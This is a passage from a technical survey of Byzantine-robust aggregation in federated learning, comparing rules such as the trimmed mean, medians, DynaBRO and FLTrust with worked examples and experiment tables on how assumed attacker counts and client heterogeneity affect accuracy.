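The first three intervals overlap and the fourth lies far outside them, so the search stops at f̂ = 2, the true number of adversaries. The rule may return any value between 0.29 and 2.48, including the trimmed mean of 1.38.

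### Why heterogeneous clients break the method

Jain and colleagues assume that the clean samples all come from one distribution and that the error function e is known. In one of their examples, the data follow a normal distribution whose spread is fixed in advance.

The argument about overlapping balls does not require clients to share one distribution. It uses only the guarantee at each level, and a bound on κ holds for any set of benign updates, however different they are. The second assumption fails for heterogeneous clients, because the guaranteed error depends on V and the server does not know how much benign updates differ. This difference also changes during training, because heterogeneity depends on the current model.

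The choice of V matters as much as the choice of f̂ did. In the earlier example, twelve of the 16 clients send 0 and four send 1. If the server sets V = 0.1875, the spread when all 16 are benign, the search goes down to f̂ = 0 and returns the plain mean, 0.25, so the four unusual clients keep their full influence. If the server sets V = 0.0001, the search stops at f̂ = 4 and returns a value within about 0.02 of 0, so the four lose nearly all their influence.

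Jain and colleagues prove that no method can work if it knows neither the number of attackers nor the spread of the benign clients' values. In a small version of their example, nine clients send 0 and one sends 21, and the server's answer must be within 1 of the benign average whenever the benign clients all agree or nobody is attacking. If the client at 21 is an attacker, the benign average is 0 and the answer must be at most 1. If that client is benign, the average is 2.1 and the answer must be at least 1.1. The server cannot tell these cases apart, so it cannot satisfy both requirements. This is the earlier indistinguishability argument with the spread as the unknown.

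If the operator knows a tight limit on the spread, a simpler rule also works without an adversary count. The server repeatedly removes the update farthest from the mean of the remaining updates, and stops when their spread falls to the order of the known limit.

The paper includes one case in which the error function is unknown at first, a random graph where every possible link exists with the same unknown probability. The method roughly estimates that probability at the highest corruption level, then uses the estimate to calculate the error function. This works because the probability determines both the average and the spread, whereas the average of client updates gives no information about their spread.

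The method also estimates a fixed quantity, whereas federated learning aggregates new updates in every round. Jain and colleagues leave open the extension to gradient descent.

### The truncated-quadratic rule

Wang and colleagues propose a rule that estimates the spread from the updates themselves and accepts a rough count. It looks for the point v that minimises

Σᵢ min(‖xᵢ − v‖², τ²)/2.

An update closer than τ counts as it would in an ordinary mean. Beyond τ the loss is constant, so a distant update has no pull on the result. Centred clipping, an earlier rule, shortens distant updates, but each still pulls on the result with strength τ. Wang and colleagues show that when benign updates differ, this pull biases the result even with few attackers, and that the bias grows with the Byzantine fraction and heterogeneity.

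The server starts from a guess v and repeats one step, in which it adds (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − v) to v, counting only the updates within τ. The theorem sets the cut-off at

τ² = ((1 − δ)/δ) × (D² + V),

where δ is now the Byzantine fraction f/n, D is the distance from v to the benign average and V is the benign spread. The server knows none of the three. It replaces the benign average with the coordinate-wise median. For V, it takes the median distance from that median in each coordinate, squares it and adds up the results. For δ it uses f̂/n.

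The paper assumes that the entered count f̂ is at least the true count f, and warns that training may diverge otherwise. It proves that the rule stays robust for any such f̂ below n/2, with an error that grows with f̂, and suggests entering the largest permitted value. The theory gives little support for that advice. The bound is κ = 4δ/(1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ))), which is 2.4 for four Byzantine clients out of 25. If the operator enters 12 instead of four, the same formula gives about 2,400. The bound for the median, which needs no count, is 6.1.

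In the simulations, the rule did far better than this bound suggests. On handwritten digits, setting f̂ to its largest permitted value gave about the same accuracy as setting it to the true number, while the trimmed mean and Krum did poorly under some attacks. With six Byzantine clients out of 20, the rule's lowest accuracy over six attacks was 93.4%, compared with 86.8% for the next best rule. One of the attacks used updates seven times as long as the benign average, which suits a rule that ignores distant updates. When seven attackers kept their updates close to the benign ones, the rule reached 91.5%, below the 94.3% of the Huber rule, which Wang and colleagues prove equivalent to centred clipping. Their accuracy tables contain no run without attackers.

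A rule that estimates the spread can still discard an unusual minority, because the estimate describes only the majority. With twelve clients at 0 and four at 1, the median and the median distance from it are both 0. The estimated spread is therefore zero, the cut-off shrinks as v approaches 0, and the rule discards all four clients at 1.

### Byzantine clients whose identities change

The theorems on whole training runs usually assume that the same clients are Byzantine throughout. In practice, a client may fail for an hour, or an attacker may misbehave only in some rounds to avoid detection. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* showed that training cannot converge if the Byzantine clients change in every round. In *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024) study how many changes training can tolerate, and one version of DynaBRO, their method,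 also needs no adversary count.

Byzantine clients can hide a bias within the random noise of benign gradients. Larger batches of training examples reduce this noise but require more computation. DynaBRO gets most of the benefit at a lower cost by choosing the batch size at random. In each round the server draws a number J, which is 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼, and so on. Clients compute gradients on batches of 1, 2^(J−1) and 2^J examples, and the server aggregates each size separately. Writing g_N for the result with batches of N, it then forms

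g₁ + 2^J × (g_{2^J} − g_{2^(J−1)}).

The factor 2^J cancels the probability of drawing J, so on average the differences add up to the result for the largest batch allowed, which has about as many examples as there are training rounds, T. The expected computation per round grows only with the logarithm of T. If the two larger batches give results that differ by more than noise could explain, the server uses g₁ alone.

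Each estimate depends only on the current round, so identity changes between rounds do no harm, but changes within a round can spoil a client's batch. Dorfman and colleagues prove that the method nearly matches the best known long-run rate for fixed identities if changes within a round affect no more than about √T of the T rounds. For 10,000 rounds, that is about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

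The version without a count uses the median-filtered mean. The server looks for an update that has more than half of all updates within a distance of R/2, and averages every update within R of it. If no such update exists, the server returns zero. The server also shortens its training steps according to the lengths of the aggregated gradients so far, so the step size does not depend on the Byzantine fraction either.

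The operator has to supply a limit on the noise in benign gradients, because R is proportional to it. Unlike the medians, the rule returns the plain mean if nobody attacks and all updates lie within R of the chosen one. However, it is not (f, κ)-robust, because if the benign updates are identical and an attacker's update lies within R of them, the result moves even though the benign spread is zero.

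All clients must also draw their data from the same distribution. R shrinks as the batch grows because larger batches reduce the noise. Larger batches do not reduce the differences between clients' datasets, so with heterogeneous clients R would eventually fall below those differences, and the rule would exclude unusual clients or return zero.

The count-free version also tolerates fewer rounds in which the identities of the Byzantine clients change than the version that takes the Byzantine fraction as input. Dorfman and colleagues leave open whether this loss is unavoidable.

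Their experiments do not test the count-free version, since the server used the trimmed mean or the coordinate-wise median and left out the check on the larger batches. In one experiment, eight of 17 clients were Byzantine, and a new random set of eight took over every K rounds. DynaBRO's accuracy stayed stable for every K down to five. The standard alternative, in which each client sends a running average of its past gradients, failed at K = 100 when the average covered about 100 rounds, because the average from a client that had just turned benign still included its earlier attack.

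### When the plain mean is the better choice

The plain mean also needs no adversary count. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* found that it can beat robust rules when attackers only falsify labels. The paper assumes that the poisoned clients otherwise follow the protocol exactly. Its motivating example is a closed email system where the provider trains its spam filter on users' reports, and some users mark spam as legitimate mail.

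Let ξ be the largest distance between any benign client's gradient and the average benign gradient, and let A be the same limit for the poisoned clients. If a fraction δ of the clients is poisoned, the plain mean differs from the benign average by δ times the poisoned clients' average deviation, which is at most δA. For a robust rule, the error is at most ρξ, where ρ is a constant of the rule that can never be below δ/(1 − 2δ) or 1, whichever is smaller. After many steps of gradient descent, the bound on the squared length of the benign clients' average gradient is

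10δ²A² for the plain mean and 10ρ²ξ² for a robust rule.

With one poisoned client among ten, the smallest possible ρ is 0.125, so the mean has the smaller bound whenever A is below 1.25ξ. For the trimmed mean, the paper proves a ρ of 1.125, so the mean has the smaller bound up to A = 11.25ξ. These comparisons are between upper bounds, so the actual errors could rank differently.

The result depends on A being finite and not much larger than ξ. The paper proves this for softmax regression, a simple classifier. There, the gradient from one training example is at most twice as long as its feature vector, whatever its label, so a false label cannot make it arbitrarily large. If each benign client holds a single class and no two share one, ξ is as large as A up to a constant factor. The extended version of the paper proves a matching lower bound for all algorithms that treat clients alike, so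 in this case the mean's error has the best possible order for any poisoned fraction. The trimmed mean's bound is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − 2δ)², which is 25 when 40% of clients are poisoned.

The experiments used two image datasets and ten clients, one of them poisoned. The poisoned client either relabeled each digit b as 9 − b or changed every label to the one the current model considered least likely. When all clients had similar data, the mean had no advantage, and in softmax regression it was visibly worse than the robust rules. When each client held a single class, the mean was the most accurate rule, and the trimmed mean failed when training neural networks. No rule could then match training without an attack, because the poisoned client held the only images of its class.

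The extended version also varied the heterogeneity and the share of labels that the poisoned client flipped, from 0% to 100%. At Dirichlet α = 0.01, the mean did best at every share, including 0%, where there was no attack and the robust rules could only lose accuracy. At α = 0.03, the mean did best up to a share of 80%.

None of this applies to clients that can send arbitrary updates, because A then has no limit. It does not apply to all data poisoning either. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) considers attackers who can replace their whole dataset, inputs as well as labels. For a class of well-behaved error functions, it proves that with f such clients, any algorithm of the usual gradient-based kind has an error of at least order (f/n)G². The trimmed mean, combined with running averages of each client's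 gradients, achieves the same order even against Byzantine clients. Preparing for arbitrary updates, rather than only for poisoned data, therefore increases this error by at most a constant factor. The two papers reach different conclusions because a false label changes a gradient by a limited amount, while a false input can change it by any amount. An operator who relies on the plain mean needs to be confident that attackers control only the labels.

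### What the operator still has to know

| Method | The operator supplies | The clients must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | nothing | benign majority |
| Search over corruption levels | limit on the benign spread | Byzantine share that the original rule can survive |
| Truncated-quadratic rule | f̂ of at least f | benign majority |
| Median-filtered mean in DynaBRO | limit on the noise in benign gradients | benign majority, same data distribution, few identity changes within rounds |
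| Plain mean | nothing | attackers alter only labels, and A is not much larger than ξ |

All of these rules except the plain mean need a benign majority among the clients that the server selects in each round. A benign majority in the whole population does not guarantee this. If 30% of a large population is Byzantine and the server draws ten clients at random, at least half of them are Byzantine in about 15% of rounds. With 30 clients per round, this happens in about 1.7% of rounds. In any such round, the medians cannot stop the attackers from moving the model as far as they like.

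## Simulations of preset rules with and without attackers

The worst cases in the theorems require two groups of clients, with perfect agreement within each group. Simulations show how much a wrong f̂ reduces accuracy when benign updates vary as they do in ordinary training.

### Accuracy at every setting of f̂

Chen and colleagues tested their theory on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They divided the 50,000 training images equally among 16 clients, drew each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, and trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network. They ran the trimmed mean on the server with each f̂ from 0 to 7. In half the runs all 16 clients were benign, and in the other half four were Byzantine and sent random noise. The table gives the accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 10%.

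| f̂ | α = 0.1, no attackers | α = 0.1, four attackers | α = 1, no attackers | α = 1, four attackers | α = 10, no attackers | α = 10, four attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.61 | 10.01 | 78.76 | 10.11 | 80.24 | 10.01 |
| 1 | 62.28 | 12.85 | 77.31 | 10.04 | 79.45 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 53.01 | 9.17 | 77.13 | 10.00 | 79.63 | 9.85 |
| 3 | 51.87 | 11.46 | 76.76 | 23.98 | 78.28 | 25.70 |
| 4 | 48.47 | 54.58 | 76.80 | 74.19 | 77.93 | 75.80 |
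| 5 | 47.25 | 49.83 | 76.93 | 73.53 | 77.67 | 75.77 |
| 6 | 45.27 | 47.65 | 75.32 | 72.62 | 77.91 | 74.35 |
| 7 | 43.38 | 43.69 | 75.01 | 72.45 | 77.87 | 74.02 |

Two random images from the same client share a label 55% of the time at α = 0.1, 18% at α = 1 and 11% at α = 10. Without attackers, the most cautious setting lowers accuracy by 2.4 percentage points at α = 10, where the clients' data are similar. At α = 0.1, it lowers accuracy by 22.2 points, a third of what the plain mean reaches.

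Accuracy falls as f̂ grows, which is consistent with the theorems, but the curve has a different shape. The lower limit on κ rises slowly at first and then faster as f̂ grows. At α = 0.1, accuracy instead falls fastest at the start, and more than half of the total loss has occurred by f̂ = 2. An operator who used the formula to decide how high f̂ could be set with little loss of accuracy would underestimate the loss from the first two increments.

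Some differences in the table are too small to interpret, because it gives only one accuracy per setting and no spread between runs. At α = 10, for example, the accuracy rises slightly from f̂ = 1 to 2 and again from 5 to 6. The comparison between values of α is also slightly confounded. At α = 0.1 the clients made one pass over their data in each of 800 rounds, while at the other two values they made two passes in each of 400 rounds. The amount of training was the same, but the server applied the trimmed mean twice as many times at α = 0.1, where the clients were most heterogeneous.

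With four attackers, every setting below four fails. At f̂ = 3, just one too low, accuracy at α = 10 is 25.7% instead of 75.8%. Accuracy is still better than guessing because of the type of attack. If the noise is much larger than the benign values, each of the four noise values in a coordinate is about equally likely to lie above or below all the benign ones. All four lie on the same side in one out of eight coordinates, and at f̂ = 3 a noise value remains after trimming only in those. At f̂ = 2, noise remains in five out of eight coordinates, and at f̂ = 1 in all of them. At f̂ = 3, noise with a weight of one tenth in an eighth of the coordinates was therefore enough to ruin most of the training.

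Unexpectedly, at α = 0.1 and f̂ = 4, the model was six points more accurate with four attackers than with none. This is probably because the trimmed mean removes eight values per coordinate in either case. When four of the eight are noise, it removes a third of the benign values, compared with half when there are no attackers. At f̂ = 7 the shares are nearly equal (83% with attackers and 88% without), and so are the accuracies. At the milder settings, attackers lowered the accuracy by two to three points, perhaps because a quarter of the training images belonged to clients that sent noise.

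These results give a rough estimate of how likely an attack must be for protection to be worthwhile. Suppose the operator must choose between the plain mean and f̂ = 4, and that there will be either no attackers or four of this kind. At α = 10, f̂ = 4 lowers accuracy by 2.3 points without an attack and raises it by 65.8 points with one, so it gives higher expected accuracy if the probability of an attack exceeds about 3%. At α = 0.1, the loss is 17.1 points and the gain is 44.6, so the probability must exceed 28%. An operator who considers a ruined model much worse than a mediocre one would accept the protection at lower probabilities.

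### A second set of no-attack experiments

Yang and colleagues also ran experiments without attackers, and the results supported their theorems. Deep Paper, a website that summarises research papers, gives approximate figures for the same network and dataset. At α = 0.1, raising f̂ from 0 to 7 reduced accuracy from about 89% to about 40% with Multi-Krum and to 10% with the trimmed mean. These figures are second-hand, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its exact size.

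The trimmed mean did much worse here than in the grid by Chen and colleagues, where it still reached 43% at f̂ = 7. The plain mean did much better here. Yang and colleagues study clients that send one gradient per round. With equal amounts of data per client, averaging these gradients amounts to training on the pooled data, so heterogeneity does not lower the plain mean's accuracy. In the grid by Chen and colleagues, clients take 49 training steps between rounds and drift towards their own data, which makes the average of their models less accurate even without a robust rule. Part of the accuracy lost to heterogeneity is therefore already missing at f̂ = 0, which could make the trimmed mean look less harmful.

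According to Deep Paper, nearest-neighbour mixing raised the trimmed mean's accuracy from 10% to about 86% when the mixing step was configured for one Byzantine client. Much of that gain comes from giving up protection against more than one attacker. At this setting, the server averages each update with all the others except the one farthest away. If two attackers send very distant updates, one of them enters every benign client's average, and trimming cannot then remove it.

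Based on the experiments, Nanjing University's *ICML 2025 Accepted Papers* (2025) recommends using a robust rule for most of the training, then switching to plain averaging near the end if the machines are healthy. The reasoning is sound for benign clients. In the earlier example, a rule with f̂ = 4 leaves the model at 0, although the best common value is −0.25. Switching to the plain mean would start to move the model towards −0.25. If each round closes a tenth of the gap, 12% of it remains after twenty rounds.

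The method suits a data centre, where the main danger is a machine that crashes or returns garbage and the operator can check for faults. In federated learning, an attacker can behave well until the switch and then attack when no defence is in place.

### Clients with rare data

Part of the no-attack loss has a simple cause. An image classifier usually has one bias per class, a parameter that raises or lowers the probability the model gives that class. For each client, the gradient for this bias is the average probability the model gives the class on the client's images, minus the class's true share of those images. Training moves the bias in the direction opposite to the gradient.

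Suppose one of 16 clients has only pictures of cats and no other client has any. Its gradient for the cat bias is negative, so its update pushes the bias up, while the other 15 updates push it down a little. Under the plain mean, the updates cancel out when the model gives cats an average probability of 1/16, which is correct. With f̂ = 1, the trimmed mean removes the cat client's value in every round, because it is always at the extreme. The remaining values all push the bias down, so the model learns not to predict cats. If two clients hold the cats, they keep some influence at f̂ = 1 and lose it at f̂ = 2.

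At α = 0.1, a class makes up more than half of the images at only about 1.2 of the 16 clients on average. Trimming one or two values at each end can therefore remove most of the support for a class. This is consistent with the largest single drop in the grid, 9.3 points between f̂ = 1 and f̂ = 2, but Chen and colleagues do not report accuracy by class, which could confirm this explanation.

Overall accuracy does not show how the loss is distributed across classes. The fall from 65.6% to 53.0% at f̂ = 2 is almost exactly what would happen if the model lost two of the ten classes completely and kept its accuracy on the others, or if it became a fifth less accurate on every class. In the first case, a client whose photographs nearly all belong to a lost class would receive a useless model, while clients with common classes might notice no change.

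Without attackers, the trimmed mean falsely excludes 2f̂ of the 16 values in each coordinate, which is 12.5% of all benign values at f̂ = 1 and 87.5% at f̂ = 7. The published accuracies do not show whether every client loses the same share or a few clients lose nearly everything, although a simulation could record this with almost no extra computation.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2022) presents bucketing, an early attempt to reduce this kind of harm. The server divides the updates into small random groups, averages each group, and applies a robust rule to the averages. If there are sixteen benign clients, twelve at 0 and four at 1, and the rule is the median, the result without bucketing is always 0. With random pairs, the four unusual clients land in four different pairs in about 62% of rounds. The median is then 0.25,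 which equals the benign average, and in the other rounds it is still 0. Over many rounds, the result averages 0.15, so the unusual clients recover more than half of their proper influence.

Bucketing lowers the tolerance for attackers, because one Byzantine client corrupts its whole group. The median of 16 updates withstands seven attackers, but only three when the updates are grouped into eight pairs. Allouah and colleagues report that random grouping also weakens the worst-case guarantee, and bucketing failed against stronger attacks in their experiments.

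### Assuming only a few attackers

Karimireddy and colleagues also suggest choosing the assumed Byzantine share according to how difficult an attack should be, since an attacker would have to control that fraction of all clients to succeed. They recommend that anyone who claims robustness state the assumed share. If the operator knows that attackers will be few, they advise a share of 5% to 10%, which they think has almost no effect on convergence.

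The grid by Chen and colleagues supports this advice only when clients are fairly similar. At a setting of one client in 16 (6.25%), the trimmed mean loses 0.8 points at α = 10 and 1.5 at α = 1, but 3.3 at α = 0.1. With so few clients, the next possible setting is 12.5%, so an operator who rounds up for safety loses 12.6 points at α = 0.1.

### Attackers within the benign spread

The random noise in the grid is an obvious attack, and the trimmed mean handles it well once f̂ is high enough. An attacker may instead send values that look ordinary. Yin and colleagues warned in 2018 that moderate values from Byzantine machines are hard to detect and can still cause a significant loss.

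In a one-coordinate example, forty benign clients send values that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and ten Byzantine clients send 0.5σ. The operator knows there are ten attackers and sets f̂ = 10.

1. About twelve benign values lie above 0.5σ, so the ten highest values all come from benign clients.
2. The ten lowest values are also benign.
3. The rule removes these twenty values and keeps twenty benign values, which average about 0, together with all ten values from the attackers.
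4. The result is (20 × 0 + 10 × 0.5σ)/30, or about 0.17σ.

The trimmed mean removes half of the benign values and keeps every attacker's value at full weight, even though f̂ is correct. This raises the attackers' share of the average from a fifth to a third. The plain mean of all fifty values would be off by only 0.10σ.

The next table shows the error for other settings, and for attackers who send 20σ instead.

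| f̂ | Attackers at 0.5σ | Attackers at 20σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain mean) | 0.10σ | 4.00σ |
| 5 | 0.13σ | 2.71σ |
| 10 | 0.17σ | 0.42σ |
| 15 | 0.24σ | 0.35σ |
| 24 (median) | 0.32σ | 0.32σ |

When attackers send moderate values, each increase in f̂ makes the result worse and no trimming would be best, but when they send distant values, no trimming is by far the worst choice. The best f̂ therefore depends on the attack, which the operator has not yet seen when setting it. The peak at f̂ = f in the CIFAR-10 grid reflects the attack used there as well as the rule, and a grid with moderate attackers could peak elsewhere.

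The distant attackers cause a larger absolute error in the trimmed mean at f̂ = 10, because the rule removes all of them from the top but also removes ten benign values from the bottom. Moderate values have the advantage that they give the operator no sign of an attack. An error of 0.17σ is about as large as the chance variation of the benign average, which is 0.16σ for forty clients, and is far below the theoretical bound of 1.6σ for these numbers.

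Rules that compare whole updates are more vulnerable to moderate values. If the model has d independent coordinates like this one, a typical benign update lies about σ√d from the benign average, and an attacker's update lies half as far away. Two benign updates are about 1.41σ√d apart, while an attacker's update and a benign one are about 1.12σ√d apart. Krum selects an update that is close to its neighbours, so it would select one from an attacker. Multi-Krum, set to discard ten updates and average forty, would discard ten benign clients and keep all ten attackers, giving an error of about 0.13σ in every coordinate. It would return the benign average exactly against the distant attackers. Norm clipping would not help against the moderate values, since the attackers' updates are not longer than the benign ones.

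Attacks in this family exploit the natural spread of benign updates, so greater heterogeneity lets malicious updates deviate further without being excluded. Other families exploit knowledge of the aggregation rule, or the blindness to direction of rules that measure only distance.

Attackers of this kind did limited damage to Wang and colleagues' truncated-quadratic rule on handwritten digits, where it kept accuracy above 90%. But classifying handwritten digits is an easy task, and many defences look good on it.

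The literature may exaggerate the danger. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) notes that many attacks assume detailed knowledge of the benign updates or of the server's rule, and that some researchers therefore consider their severity overstated. The attackers in the example need good estimates of the benign average and σ, which both change from round to round. The paper also criticises the defences, because researchers often design them for one kind of attacker or for simplified settings without the heterogeneity of real clients. A defence's success against a weak simulated attack is therefore no better evidence of how it would perform in practice than its failure against an all-knowing attacker.

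### Why a small bias outlasts random noise

An error of 0.17σ in one round would hardly matter, but the errors add up if the attackers push the same way in every round and nothing in the data pulls the parameter back. After 100 rounds, the pushes total 17σ. The chance errors of the benign average, about 0.16σ per round, partly cancel because some are positive and others negative. Their sum typically grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so it is about 1.6σ after 100 rounds. The attackers' bias, about as large as this noise after one round, is then about ten times larger. After 400 rounds, it is more than twenty times larger.

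The data usually pull the parameter back, which stops the growth but does not remove the bias. Suppose every benign client has the error function w²/2, whose gradient is w, and the server subtracts a fraction γ of the aggregated gradient from w each round. With an added error of 0.17σ, the aggregated gradient is zero at w = −0.17σ, so the model settles there instead of at 0. At γ = 0.1, it covers 65% of that distance in ten rounds and 88% in twenty.

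The noise, by contrast, makes the model fluctuate around its resting point by about 0.16σ × √(γ/(2 − γ)), which is 0.036σ at γ = 0.1 and 0.011σ at γ = 0.01. Smaller steps therefore reduce this fluctuation, as in ordinary training, but leave the resting point at −0.17σ. The operator would see the model converge smoothly and have no reason to suspect that it had converged to the wrong place.

The convergence theorem of Allouah and colleagues has the same structure. Their bound on the squared gradient is 4κG² plus a term proportional to 1/T, where T is the number of rounds, so running more rounds shrinks only the second term.

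Error can accumulate this way even without an attacker. When the trimmed mean removes the same unusual clients in every round, the error also has the same sign each time. This is a plausible explanation for the accuracy losses in the no-attack columns of the grid, which persisted after hundreds of rounds of training.

Some drawbacks of robust rules shrink with more training. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) points out that Krum uses only one gradient per round and so loses the noise reduction that averaging provides. With n clients and no attackers, it can need up to n times as many steps as the plain mean, or 16 times as many for 16 clients. With f attackers, a rule that used every benign gradient would need only n/(n − f) times as many, or 1.33 times for four attackers among the 16. If the benign clients all draw from the same distribution, Krum is slower but can eventually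 catch up.

Momentum reduces how far moderate attackers can deviate without being noticed. Each client sends a running average of its past gradients, which varies less from round to round than a single gradient. If the average gives 90% of its weight to past gradients and 10% to the newest, the random part of the standard deviation falls to 23% of its former value. Attackers who stay half a standard deviation from the mean can then shift the trimmed mean by only 0.04σ instead of 0.17σ. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy* (2022) tested client momentum with a robust server rule against four attacks on three image datasets, including CIFAR-10, and found that using both worked best. The running averages lag behind the current gradient, which complicates the proofs.

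Averaging over time cannot reduce permanent differences between clients' datasets. If random noise and these differences each contribute half of the variance in the example, the same momentum lowers the standard deviation only to 0.73σ, and the shift is still 0.12σ.

### A study in which the assumed level mattered little

Evidence from statistics appears to contradict the steep losses in the CIFAR-10 grid. In *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, Anderson and Phillips (2025) compared about a dozen estimators of the mean of a partly corrupted dataset, including the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and the trimmed mean. Several methods need an assumed corruption level τ, which should be at least the true level η. Most estimators were reportedly barely sensitive to the choice of τ. The best methods came close to the mean of the uncorrupted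 data, even with fewer samples than dimensions.

Much of the difference comes from the data. In most of these experiments, the uncorrupted samples all came from one normal distribution with a known covariance. Because a normal distribution is symmetric, trimming too much from both ends leaves the centre in place and only slightly increases the random error. The same trimming moves the centre of a skewed distribution. The table compares uncorrupted data from a normal distribution with uncorrupted data from an exponential distribution, in which most values are small and a few are large.

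| Share trimmed at each end | Normal: increase in random error | Exponential: bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 3% | 0.17σ |
| 20% | 7% | 0.24σ |
| 50% (median) | 25% | 0.31σ |

More samples reduce the random error for the normal distribution but not the bias for the exponential distribution. Updates from heterogeneous clients can be much more skewed than an exponential distribution, as in the example where one client held all the cat data.

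Anderson and Phillips also estimated each mean only once, whereas a federated server aggregates hundreds of times and starts each round from the previous round's result. An error too small to matter in a single estimate can therefore have the cumulative effect described above. They included less regular data from the internal representations of language and image models, but the best method consistently outperformed the others only when the uncorrupted samples were reasonably close to normal.

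In some of their tests, an adversary could delete genuine samples as well as add false ones. The deletions caused a persistent error that was hard to avoid with any of the methods. This supports the concern about preset thresholds, because a rule that removes the same unusual benign clients in every round deletes genuine samples in much the same way, even without an adversary.

A preset cut-off can also fail when samples are scarce. Some of the methods find the direction in which the data vary most and start removing samples if the variance in that direction exceeds 1 + 3τ log(1/τ), which is 1.69 for τ = 0.1. The true variance is 1 in every direction, but in a clean sample with as many dimensions as data points, the largest measured variance is about 4, so the methods remove genuine samples. Anderson and Phillips corrected this by adding a term that depends on √(d/n), where d is the number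 of dimensions and n is the number of samples. Federated learning has far more parameters than clients, so a cut-off derived for plentiful data can cause false exclusions there too.

The two sets of results are compatible where their conditions are similar. At α = 10, where clients have nearly the same mix of classes, Chen and colleagues also found little sensitivity to overestimation. With four attackers, raising f̂ from 4 to 7 led to a loss of 1.8 points, compared with 10.9 at α = 0.1. The comparison does not extend to underestimation, because τ in the statistical study was meant to be an upper limit. In the CIFAR-10 grid, setting f̂ one too low led to a loss of about 50 points even at α = 10.

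## Trust scores computed from a single round

A preset f̂ makes the server trim or discard the same number of updates in every round. With a trust score, that number can vary, and the server need not exclude anyone in a round where every update scores well. The simplest scores use only information from the current round. They are based on data on the server, an error that the client itself measures, or a comparison with the other clients' updates.

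### FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server a root dataset of about 100 clean examples, which its operator collects and labels by hand. In each round, the server trains the current model on these examples as a client would, and obtains its own update x₀. It then combines the clients' updates as follows:

1. It computes the cosine cᵢ = xᵢ·x₀ / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖x₀‖), which is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.
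2. It sets the trust score sᵢ = max(0, cᵢ).
3. It rescales each update to the length of its own, yᵢ = (‖x₀‖/‖xᵢ‖) xᵢ.
4. It returns the weighted average Σᵢ sᵢyᵢ / Σᵢ sᵢ.

Suppose the model has two parameters, x₀ is (1, 0) and three clients take part.

| Client | Update | Trust score | Rescaled update | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | (0.80, 0.60) | 74% |
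| Benign, unusual data | (0.14, −0.48) | 0.28 | (0.28, −0.96) | 26% |
| Byzantine | (−30, 40) | 0 | (−0.60, 0.80) | 0% |

The result is (0.67, 0.20), whereas the plain mean would be (−9.69, 13.37). Rescaling doubles the length of the unusual client's update. Cao and colleagues lengthen short updates because they expect these to come from benign clients more often than from attackers.

FLTrust doesn't need f̂, but it has a preset threshold, a cosine of zero. If the unusual client had sent (−0.14, −0.48), its score would have been zero too. An attacker who knows x₀ can send an update with a positive cosine. If the Byzantine client sends (0.6, −0.8), it gets a score of 0.6, more than twice the unusual client's, and moves the second coordinate of the result from 0.20 to −0.16.

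The damage is limited however many clients are Byzantine, so FLTrust doesn't require a benign majority. All rescaled updates are as long as x₀, and those with a positive score point at least partly in its direction, so their average is never longer than x₀ and never points away from it. Cao and colleagues prove that the final model stays within a fixed distance of the best one for any number of Byzantine clients. The proof assumes that the root dataset and all clients' data come from one distribution, and that the error function curves upwards everywhere, which excludes heterogeneous clients and neural networks. The bound also grows with √(d/m₀), where d is the number of parameters and m₀ the number of root examples. For 100,000 parameters and 100 examples, this factor is about 32, so the guarantee is weak for a root dataset of the proposed size.

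### The original experiments

Most of the evidence for FLTrust came from simulations on six datasets, with 100 clients on four of them and 30 or 40 on the others. Every client took part in every round and took one training step each time, and 20% of the clients were Byzantine. On CIFAR-10, about half of each client's images came from one class and the rest from the other nine. Two random images from one client share a label 28% of the time, which puts the heterogeneity between α = 1 and α = 0.1 in the grid by Chen and colleagues. Krum and the trimmed mean received the exact number of attackers. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 in percent, except in the last column, which gives the percentage of test images carrying the attacker's trigger that the model misclassified as the attacker's target class.

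| Rule | No attack | Attack designed for the trimmed mean | Attack designed for FLTrust | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 16 | 81 | 90 | 100 |
| Krum | 54 | 51 | 58 | 7 |
| Trimmed mean | 24 | 72 | 69 | 96 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 25 | 75 | 82 | 96 |
| FLTrust | 18 | 20 | 20 | 2 |

Without an attack, FLTrust's error was two points higher than that of plain averaging, while the trimmed mean's was eight points higher. Across all six datasets, no untargeted attack raised FLTrust's error more than four points above that of plain averaging without attackers. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust withstood the attack designed against it when up to 60% of clients were Byzantine. None of the preset rules offers a guarantee at that share.

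Cao and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, testing on handwritten digits with heterogeneous clients. The complete method had an error of 5% without an attack. Training on the root dataset alone gave an error of 21%, so the clients' data improved the model. When the server kept negative cosines as negative weights, the error was 28% without an attack and at least 90% under most attacks. Without rescaling, a backdoor attack that sends very long updates raised the error to 94%. In another variant, the server included its own update in the average with a score of 1, and the attack designed for FLTrust raised the error to 94%.

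Clients that take only one training step per round have little chance to drift towards their own data. Longer local training would probably make benign updates point in more varied directions and so lower their trust scores.

### When the root data differ from the clients' data

In the main experiments, the root dataset was a random sample of the clients' own clean data. Few operators could expect such a close match, so Cao and colleagues also varied the share of root examples from one class and spread the rest over the other nine. The table gives the error in percent.

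| Share from one class | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack designed for FLTrust | Digits, no attack | Digits, attack designed for FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 18 | 20 | 5 | 6 |
| 40% | 18 | 27 | 6 | 8 |
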